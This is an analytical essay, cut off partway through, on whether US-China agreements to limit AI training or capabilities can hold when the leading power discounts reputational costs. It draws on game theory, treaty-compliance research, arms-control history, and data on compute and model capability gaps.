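# Can international AI agreements hold when the leading power discounts reputational costs?

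## Background: agreements without an enforcer, and who leads in AI

International agreements on AI safety are commitments between governments to limit, supervise or report on the development of artificial intelligence. No world government can make the parties keep these commitments. States still keep most of their agreements, and one common explanation is that a state with a record of broken promises loses future partners. That explanation is weaker when the most powerful party cares little about losing partners.

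Suppose two states are negotiating an agreement to stop training AI systems above a certain size. The stronger one has better models and many more chips, and its leaders say openly that they do not care what other governments think of their promises. If both states keep the agreement, both are safer. If the weaker state stops and the stronger one carries on in secret, the weaker state may never catch up. Before signing, the weaker state needs to know what, other than concern for reputation, would hold the stronger one to the agreement.

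The stronger state in this example is the leading power, meaning the state with the most capable AI and the most computing power. The United States currently holds that position, but another state could take it.

### Treaties, declarations and the lack of an enforcer

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. In a political declaration, governments jointly state what they believe or intend, but take on no legal duty to act. For example, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in 2023 that the most capable AI systems could cause serious harm.

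The form also affects how a government joins and leaves an agreement. A US president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can join a declaration without a vote. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause with a notice period, so leaving an agreement (exit) is different from breaking its rules while still bound by it (breach). Exit is usually lawful and done openly.

No police force enforces either form of agreement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. A state that wins a case can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States and China can each veto enforcement. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by backing armed rebels in Nicaragua,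 and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

The London think tank Chatham House finds that most of the bodies that might govern AI also have no means of constraining states or AI companies, and that US withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization have undermined them further. An agreement that includes a major power therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it at every point, given how the others will respond.

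### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been. Here the players are two states, A and B, and each can pause its AI development or advance. Four letters stand for what a state gets:

- **T**: it advances while the other pauses.
- **C**: both pause.
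- **R**: both race.
- **S**: it pauses while the other advances.

R always means racing here, though textbooks often use it for the "reward" of cooperating. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with 4 the best.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
| **A advances** | T, S (4, 1) | R, R (2, 2) |

A does better by advancing whatever B does. By advancing, A gets T instead of C if B pauses, and R instead of S if B advances. The same is true for B, so both advance and get R, although both would have preferred C.

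This is why a state that wants to slow down rarely wants to do it alone. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a state slowing its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals. Almost any lasting restraint therefore requires international verification, which lets parties check that the others are complying. josefely (2026) makes a similar case in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* to readers who favour a slowdown for everyday reasons such as job losses.

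The ranking T, C, R, S is an assumption that may be wrong for a particular government. A government that expects to lose control of its own AI if it rushes ahead may rank C above T. It would then willingly pause if it could be sure the other side had too. A government that expects to win the race may rank R above C, in which case it has no reason to sign an agreement. Chatham House describes the prize as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, which helps explain why a government might prefer to race. The two sides may have different rankings, so anyone designing an agreement has to work out the four values for each side.

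The table also leaves out time. It shows a single choice that each side makes without seeing the other's. Real governments choose again every month and can react to what they observe, and most ways of holding an agreement together depend on that.

### What an AI commitment could restrict

The most detailed proposals limit the scale of training, in which developers run huge amounts of data through a model to give it its abilities. In the plan Barnett analyses, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to get around. Each state would apply these rules at home and let the others verify its compliance.

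A second option is to ban dangerous capabilities directly. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model covers any system that could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help develop one that could, or be modified to do either. Such a ban is closer to what people fear, but testers can measure a model's capabilities only after someone has trained it, when it may be too late to undo. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. For the largest open models these come to about one terabyte, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

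Governments could also agree on the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, a leading US developer, calls for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Agreements could cover military uses too. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise that would be very hard for outsiders to check.

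Incident reporting is the least demanding kind of agreement. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, is the usual thing to count because it is physical and, for now, concentrated. Barnett notes that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while only a few can run the finished model. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find training than use.

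One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A limit on compute becomes less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett collects range from 3 to 60 times less computation each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train this year would take about 33,000 next year at the lowest estimate and fewer than 1,700 at the highest. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small clusters, or to get dangerous abilities out of a permitted model by running it for longer. Barnett concludes that governments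 wanting restraint for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

### Who leads, and by how much

US companies have the best AI models, by a margin of months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that topped the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

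Government testers have found similar gaps in 2026. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the US leaders. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at the cyber abilities of models whose weights anyone can download. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

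Others think the US lead has gone. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap in model performance "has effectively closed", with the top US model only 2.7% ahead in March. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot, "all but erased" the US lead. Axios cited tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, in which Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

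On harder tests, though, Kimi K3 trailed the strongest models. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. They also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was for a model to run code of its own choosing, which Kimi K3 never did and the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind overall and guessed six.

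The estimates disagree partly because some are percentages and others are in months. A percentage compares two scores on one day, and a small difference in score can represent a long time. On Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scores 150, the gap between the best open and the best closed models was 8 points in early 2026, which Epoch AI equates with four months. Most 2026 estimates in months fall between four and eight, and that range seems the safest to plan with. The lead is real but could shrink, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

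It is less clear how the gap would change if US developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the US-derived part is large, a US pause would slow China too, and S would be less bad for the United States than the table suggests. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of that part.

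The US lead in compute is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned even less, just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total, though estimates of the smuggled amount vary more than fivefold.

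China's domestic chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the US chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the largest US site.

A country can be close to a rival in models and far behind in compute, because matching the rival's best model takes far fewer chips than running it for a whole economy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation, predicted that China would match US models within the year and that the US advantage in chips would matter more. China did not match US models in 2025 on Epoch's index, but the second prediction still looks sound. The United States has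 most of the world's chips, so it could move very quickly if it broke a pause. This raises its T and makes S worse for China.

### What it means to discount reputational costs

A reputational cost is what a state loses later because others trust its promises less after it breaks or leaves an agreement. A state discounts that cost when it gives future distrust little weight in its current decisions. It can do this and still plan decades ahead on other matters, such as energy or chip factories.

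In an invented example, a government would gain 10 by breaking an agreement. It would lose 4 at once, because its rival would resume its own programme, and 20 later, because other governments would turn down deals they would otherwise have made. A government that gives the later loss its full weight comes out 14 behind, so it keeps the agreement. One that gives it a tenth of its weight counts the 20 as 2, comes out 4 ahead and breaks the agreement. If the immediate loss were 11, neither government would gain from a breach, whatever weight it gave the later loss.

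Discounting reputation is different from having no interest in the agreement. In the table's notation, a government with no interest ranks R (both sides race) at least as high as C (both sides pause). A government that discounts reputation may well prefer C to R. If so, it wants the agreement to exist, and the only worry is that it will take T when it gets the chance.

The evidence on which of these describes the United States is mixed. Chatham House argues that the country has no incentive to bind its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate at home if it chooses. Berkowitz reports that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. Yet his administration also agreed to a dialogue with China on the risks. In a poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That suggests some interest in restraint, at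 least among voters, but neither the poll nor the dialogue shows that the government would prefer a mutual pause to a race it expects to win. If it would not, better verification or stronger penalties cannot make it want to sign, and the terms would have to offer it more.

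## Why states keep treaties that nobody can enforce

A state might keep a treaty to protect its reputation. It might also do so out of habit, for fear of retaliation, under pressure from courts and lobbies at home, or because its officials believe that a promise binds them. A government that did not care whether others trusted it could still comply for several of these other reasons.

Nobody knows how often states keep their treaties overall. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that nobody has supplied evidence for this, and that it is hard to see how anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the three borders against the two invasions. The opposite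 claim, that states keep promises only when it suits them, is just as hard to test, so the useful evidence comes from particular treaties.

### Breaches without bad intent

Chayes and Chayes, two American legal scholars, think that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. Negotiators spend years fitting the text to their governments' interests, so most states sign only terms they can accept. After that, complying is the easier course, because officials have no time to weigh the pros and cons of every rule again, and anyone who proposes an outright breach has to win the argument inside the bureaucracy. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two centuries of US foreign policy by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was serious doubt about whether to honour it.

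When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually see one of three causes: the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes years. Lack of means is a common problem in environmental treaties. A government can promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, but power stations and drivers produce the emissions, so it has to write regulations and make people follow them. A limit on AI training would raise the same difficulty. Private companies train most of the leading models, so even a willing US government would have to write domestic rules and get developers to obey them.

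When a treaty's wording is ambiguous, it can be hard to tell whether a state is cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences and allowed certain large radars only on the periphery of each country's territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably permissible, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard this as the only clear violation among the many that the United States alleged in arms control. They also mention speculation that the earlier radars were a test of how much the Americans would tolerate. If so, the vague wording made a deliberate breach easier.

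Critics call this the managerial view, because its supporters want to manage breaches instead of punishing them. The supporters recommend clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Openness can restrain even a government that wants to cheat and does not care about its reputation, since a breach is worth less if the other parties will probably discover it.

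If the managerial view is right, a leading power that ignores its reputation will still keep most of its treaty commitments, because reputation was never its main reason for complying. The designers of an AI agreement should then concentrate on precise definitions and on each government's ability to control its own companies. The view is least convincing where a government has a strong reason to cheat. Chayes and Chayes accept that wilful breaches happen but argue that they are rare. However, the gains from cheating on a frontier AI treaty would be much larger than they were for most past treaties.

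### Easy treaties and hard ones

Compliance with treaties may look good because states avoid promises that are hard to keep. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary school board member who doubts that cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without knowing how difficult the music was.

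Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so they keep it even if nobody would punish a breach.

A model of tariff cuts shows why deeper treaties need more punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal reductions. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods, and both return to high tariffs. Each country values a benefit 5% less for every period it waits. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5% reduction. As the reductions get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment could protect a reduction of only about 37%.

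Reputation plays no part in this model. A country that cheats loses the other country's cooperation on the same subject, and even a government that ignores its reputation would feel that loss if it cared about future trade. The loss must be at least as large as the cheating country's gain from the breach, but it need not match the harm to the victim. The model assumes that the victim can still punish the breach afterwards. If a country could gain a decisive lead in AI by cheating, the punishment might come too late to matter.

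The history of arms control gives the argument partial support:

| Agreement | Main terms | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Froze land-based missile launchers at about existing numbers, but left room for more submarine-launched missiles | Shallow |
| SALT II, 1979 | Reduced launchers and bombers, but left room for 50–70% more nuclear weapons | Shallow |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated intermediate- and shorter-range missiles | Deep |
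| START, 1991 | Cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30%, and warheads by 40% | Deep |

The INF Treaty and START are awkward for Downs and colleagues' claim that deep agreements generally need enforcement, because neither treaty had formal penalties. They accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement. They also argue that these two may be less deep than they look, since the Soviet system was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway. They draw a comparison with NATO, whose success nobody would judge by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the war. Soviet change explains START better than the INF Treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Alternatively, informal enforcement may have been enough, since each side could have started building missiles again if the other had cheated.

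Countries strengthened the enforcement of trade rules as the rules became more demanding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. This fits the argument that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement, but it may show only that negotiators add penalties where they expect violations.

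Some past breaches were clearly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

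Both camps cite the rules on oil tankers as support for their view. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were at least three times the limit and sometimes thirty times. In 1978, governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Nearly all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Supporters of the managerial view credit transparency, because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. The new rule made breaches easier to detect and to punish, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

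If Downs and colleagues are right, a leading power that ignores its reputation will keep shallow agreements without any pressure, because they require little that it wouldn't do anyway. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents looks shallow in this sense. A ban on large training runs would be very deep, because the leading developers would otherwise train larger models. It would hold only if the other parties could make a breach do the leading power more harm than good.

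### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the willing?

Downs and colleagues' objection is about selection bias, since the states that join a treaty may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. There is some sign of this in disarmament. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, finds that states are slower to join treaties that impose a high degree of obligation.

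The best-known dispute over selection concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the IMF's approval. New members could delay this promise by using Article XIV, which let them keep existing restrictions during a transition with no fixed end. Researchers can therefore compare members that made the promise with members that did not.

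The political scientist Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments were less likely to restrict payments once they had accepted Article VIII, even after allowing for economic conditions. They were also more likely to comply if other countries in their region did. Simmons attributed this to reputation and market competition, and thought that direct pressure from the IMF mattered less.

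Jana von Stein reanalysed the case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Governments that accept Article VIII may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot observe, such as how strongly their leaders believe in open markets. Using a statistical model that allowed for such differences, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own, and that Article VIII mainly separated governments already inclined to comply from those that were not.

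Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that selection was a real problem, but that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They also objected that von Stein's method depended on strong statistical assumptions. When they matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, they still found that the promise affected how countries behaved.

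Neither method settles the question. Matching makes two groups of countries alike only in the ways researchers can measure, and von Stein's correction depends on its assumptions about the differences they cannot measure. Even if treaties only screened, other governments could learn something from a signature. They would learn much less from a leading power's signature if it did not mind breaking its word, because it could sign without intending to comply. Simmons's explanation also relies on investors, and a government that ignores foreign ministries' opinions may still care about its standing in the markets.

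### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

The US law professor Andrew Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no preference for obeying the law. In his book *How International Law Works*, he gives three reasons why such states might still comply, summarised in *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009). If a state breaks a treaty, other parties may stop complying in return (reciprocity), punish it separately (retaliation), or trust it less in future (reputation), and Guzman relies most on reputation.

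Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* describes a state's reputation as a belief about how much it will give up to keep a promise. Suppose other governments expect a state with a good reputation to give up as much as 10 units, and a state with a bad reputation as much as 4. If keeping a promise turns out to require 7 and both states break it, the other governments trust the first state less because they expected it to comply, but they learn nothing new about the second. If keeping the promise requires 15, they expect both states to break it, so neither loses any reputation by doing so.

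Reputation therefore has the least effect where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Guzman accepts this. He compares reputation to a thumb on the scale, and writes that other concerns overwhelm the law more often in national security than in trade. On Thompson's reading of Guzman's book, reputation also does little to restrain aggressive states that do not expect to need credible promises, or pariah states with no good reputation to lose. Critics such as Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, and Brewster think that scholars overestimate reputation's effect even in ordinary cases. A leading power that openly discounts its reputation may end up in much the same position as a pariah, because once other governments expect it to break burdensome promises, another breach does little further harm to its reputation.

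That leaves reciprocity and retaliation, and Guzman has doubts about both. Reciprocity fails if the victim cannot reasonably stop complying. For example, no government could credibly threaten to mistreat its own people because another government had mistreated its citizens. Reciprocity also fails if the violator keeps benefiting from the agreement, as a polluter does when others cut their emissions. It is more promising for a pause in AI development between two rivals, because the victim of a breach can start training again. Retaliation also harms the state that carries it out, and when a breach harms many states, each would prefer that another respond.

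Thompson thinks that Guzman gives up on retaliation too early. In his model, a powerful state decides whether to punish a cheat, and the rest of the world decides whether to support it. The threat of punishment works under these conditions:

- The punishment costs the cheat more than compliance would.
- The breach harms the punishing state more than the punishment costs it.
- If other states oppose the punishment, the harm from the breach exceeds the cost of punishing and the political cost of their opposition added together.

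For example, suppose a state would lose 5 by complying and 8 if sanctioned, while the punishing state would lose 6 from the breach and 4 from imposing sanctions. The threat of sanctions is credible if other countries support them, but if other countries oppose them, it is credible only as long as the punishing state would lose less than a further 2 from that opposition.

Thompson mainly considers a rich, powerful state that punishes others. If the leading power is the one cheating, sanctions have to be larger to hurt it, and they cost more to impose. But a secret AI breakout could harm a rival far more than an illegal tariff would, so the rival should be willing to accept greater losses to respond. On the rational-choice view, without reputational concerns, the leading power will comply only if it expects a response that would hurt it more than the breach would benefit it.

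### Courts, legislatures and lobbies

Some of the pressure to keep a treaty comes from inside a country. In the United States and many other countries, treaties become part of domestic law. Legislators, judges and interest groups may then hold a government to its promise even if they don't care how much foreigners trust it.

Chayes and Chayes give an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to build a missile defence system in space. The ABM Treaty, as the United States had traditionally read it, banned testing components for such a system. The administration proposed a broader reading that would have permitted full development and testing. Congress insisted on the traditional reading, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit to review every planned test.

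Congress forced the administration to accept a limit, but it was looser than it sounds. The legal unit usually approved a test because low power or some other design feature kept the device from working as a real component. Outsiders could not necessarily see those features, and the unit's rules were secret. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Pressure at home can make a government take a treaty seriously while still leaving it to decide what the treaty means.

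The European Union has gone furthest in using domestic law to uphold treaties. As its members agreed to closer integration, they strengthened the power of the European Court of Justice to punish breaches, and European law became part of each country's law. Downs and colleagues count this as evidence for enforcement, but it fits both explanations. The United States and China share no such court.

Domestic groups can also push a government to break a treaty. Downs and colleagues blame most GATT breaches on lobbies that wanted protection from foreign competition. Their examples include US limits on sugar, Japanese limits on beef and citrus imports, and European subsidies for oilseed producers. Political leaders benefit from being able to give in to such demands occasionally, so they prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to permit some. AI developers and chip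 companies that stood to lose from a limit could press their governments in the same way.

Legislatures do not always support treaties either. In 1972 a US appeals court held that Congress may denounce a treaty if it sees fit, and that the other branches can do nothing about it. A leading power that ignores its reputation may therefore keep an agreement while powerful groups at home support it, but an election can change that support. Other parties would get even less assurance from a government that faced no independent court or legislature.

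### Officials who feel bound

Many officials may simply believe that they ought to keep a promise. Chayes and Chayes see evidence of this in the effort governments put into wording treaties, which would make little sense if they expected to ignore the result. But negotiators who fear retaliation would take just as much care. Chayes and Chayes also offer more direct evidence, quoting the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of GATT. Many of the officials who met to run the agreement had helped write it, and Hudec thought they would have been embarrassed to see its rules broken.

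Legal advice also had some influence during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. State Department lawyers argued that the United States could not lawfully attack the Soviet missiles in Cuba without the approval of the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes think this contributed to the decision to start with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, though they say it would be foolish to claim that the law determined President Kennedy's choice. Robert Kennedy, his brother, wrote afterwards that the organisation's vote had kept the United States from looking like an outlaw, which suggests concern for how others saw the country as well as a sense of duty.

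A sense of obligation could restrain a government regardless of how much it values its reputation. But this depends on which officials hold office and whether leaders listen to them. A president who openly dismisses other countries' trust may well appoint officials who take promises lightly. The designers of an agreement can choose its wording and penalties, but they have little control over what the next administration believes.

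### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from a 2022 review in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, summarise it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Their team looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. It found 224 and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. The studies dealt with trade and finance, security, human rights, humanitarian crises, the environment and maritime matters.

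Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in the other fields showed no measurable benefit overall, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

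To compare studies that measured very different things, the review converted each result into a Z-statistic, which expresses how far the result is from zero relative to its statistical uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can produce the same Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one, so the review is a better guide to whether treaties had any effect than to how large that effect was.

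Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature under negotiators' control that seemed to help. Systems for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no benefit. This supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial view, though states that accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply.

The published findings also define enforcement narrowly, as provisions for a formal sanction such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed "naming and shaming" along with fines and legal penalties. Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that a court, committee or other legal authority would deliver the sanction. Few such bodies could impose one on the leading power. Because the definition is narrow, the findings are weaker evidence about retaliation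 that a rival could carry out itself, such as resuming its own AI programme.

Group size may also matter, since treaties with fewer parties tended to have larger effects. Poirier told Nautilus that this meant fewer than about five countries, and suggested that small groups might be more like-minded or feel more accountable to one another. An agreement between the United States and China would have the advantage of few parties, but the two governments are hardly like-minded.

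Treaties appeared to have more effect when states signed them than at later stages. Writing for the website Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when a treaty entered into force. The researchers think that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal, which would support the view that officials feel bound by treaties. But a government may also sign after it has already decided to change its policy, and the treaty would then appear to have caused that change.

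The meta-analysis found no measurable effect for security treaties, but the evidence is thin. Its 82 studies covered six fields, an average of fewer than 14 per field. With so few studies, a real benefit could easily go undetected, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may have been studied too little to show one. The meta-analysis also left out treaties between only two countries, including the ABM Treaty, both SALT agreements, the INF Treaty and START, which are the closest precedents for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

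## What a powerful state loses when it breaks or leaves agreements

Where researchers have measured it, the reputational damage from leaving a treaty is real but fairly small. In the largest study, the remaining members later ratified about 8% fewer treaties with the state that had left, while states outside the treaty showed no measurable reaction. Breaking a security agreement may hurt a state more, because others may start arming against it. A government can worry about that even if it doesn't care whether anyone trusts its promises.

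### Several reputations for one state

Downs and Jones doubt that governments think of a state as having a single reputation, where breaking a promise about fishing also makes its promises about trade and defence less believable. Their analogy is a teenager who says he is an expert programmer, agrees to build you a website and gets stuck on the basics. If he had only just moved to the area, you might decide that he was untrustworthy and drop your plan to have him look after your house over the winter. If you had known him for years and he had always done his other jobs well, you would conclude only that he was worse at programming than he thought, and he could still look after the house.

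On this view, breaking one agreement should make other governments doubt a second one only if both of these are true:

- **The costs of keeping the two agreements change for similar reasons.** A recession may push a government into raising tariffs, but it gives the government no particular reason to break an arms treaty.
- **The state values the second agreement no more than the one it broke.** A government that abandons a minor fishing treaty has not shown that it would abandon NATO.

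The second condition favours powerful states. If a small country cheats its most important partner, its other partners, which it values less, have to expect the same treatment. But when a powerful country cheats a minor partner, its important partners learn very little about how it will treat them. If the United States cheated China on AI, Japan and Germany might still expect better treatment, because they are allies and China is a rival.

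A US exit from a body that deals with timber or cotton is almost no guide to how the US would treat an AI agreement. Its exits from arms control treaties are a better guide, because a limit on AI would raise similar worries about rivals catching up.

Downs and Jones also distinguish a loss of reputation from deliberate pressure. Governments imposed sanctions on Iraq for breaking its agreement on weapons inspections because they wanted to hurt it until it changed its behaviour, not to protect themselves against an unreliable trading partner. A government that merely distrusts another reduces cooperation where it is most vulnerable itself, while a government applying pressure reduces it where the other side is most vulnerable.

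### Short-lived governments and partners nobody can replace

Even when a breach damages a state's reputation, the government responsible may not bear the loss. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, notes that a state lasts indefinitely but its government may have only a few years left. Suppose a country gains 10 units of benefit from a breach at once, then loses 3 a year for ten years. The country ends up 20 worse off, but a government that expects to leave office in two years counts only 6 of the loss, so it comes out 4 ahead.

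Other governments also anticipate elections, and they may not hold a new president responsible for the last one's conduct. Brewster's example is the treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay under George W. Bush, which many commentators thought had damaged the US reputation for obeying the Geneva Conventions. If other countries blamed Bush's own policies, his successor could repair the damage quickly. If they blamed American voters, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives any president great freedom in foreign affairs, no single president could do much to improve the country's reputation, so each would have little reason to protect it.

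Partners may also be unable to exclude a violator without doing themselves too much harm. Brewster considers the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. If a country missed its Kyoto target, excluding it from later environmental treaties would harm the climate more than the missed target had. The same problem would arise with AI. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement that excluded it as a punishment would leave most of the danger uncovered. Washington knows that other countries would probably let it back in.

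### Breaches that look like threats

Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that such accounts leave out the most serious cost. When a state breaks a security agreement, others may come to fear it as well as distrust it. They may then:

- form alliances against it
- build more weapons of their own
- withhold informal help, such as votes at the UN or the use of their bases and airspace.

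Blandford thinks the breach itself makes this reaction more likely because it serves as a focal point, the game theory term for something so conspicuous that people can coordinate around it without discussing it first. Two governments might disagree about how many missiles are too many, but both can see when a third has crossed a limit it agreed to. Blandford's examples include the Soviet Union's violations of the Allies' wartime agreements, which helped cement the American alliance system at the start of the Cold War.

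It is hard to know how much of that reaction was due to the broken agreements. Soviet troops in Eastern Europe would have frightened Western governments anyway. Blandford accepts that building weapons or using force is threatening in itself, and claims only that a violation makes it more so.

If Blandford is right, a breach would still do some harm to a leading power that gave no weight to trust. It would mind if China responded by doubling its spending on military AI, even if it did not mind that China no longer believed its promises. The argument applies best to a secret training run above an agreed limit. A state that gave notice and left openly might cause less alarm, because it would not have exceeded any agreed limit.

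### What 222 treaty exits cost

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* is the most thorough measurement of what a state loses by leaving a treaty. It uses the United Nations' public register, which contains 2,579 multilateral treaties and 74,255 ratifications for 1945 to 2010. In 572 cases, a state left a treaty that still bound other members. One exit can prompt others, so Schmidt studied only the 222 that came first.

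The study compares three explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern:

- **Reputation:** exits are public, so all states should become more wary of the one that left.
- **By-product:** if an exit only reflects a change in politics or power, cooperation should start to fall before it.
- **Experience:** if governments react mainly to being let down themselves, only the remaining members should pull back. This is Schmidt's own theory.

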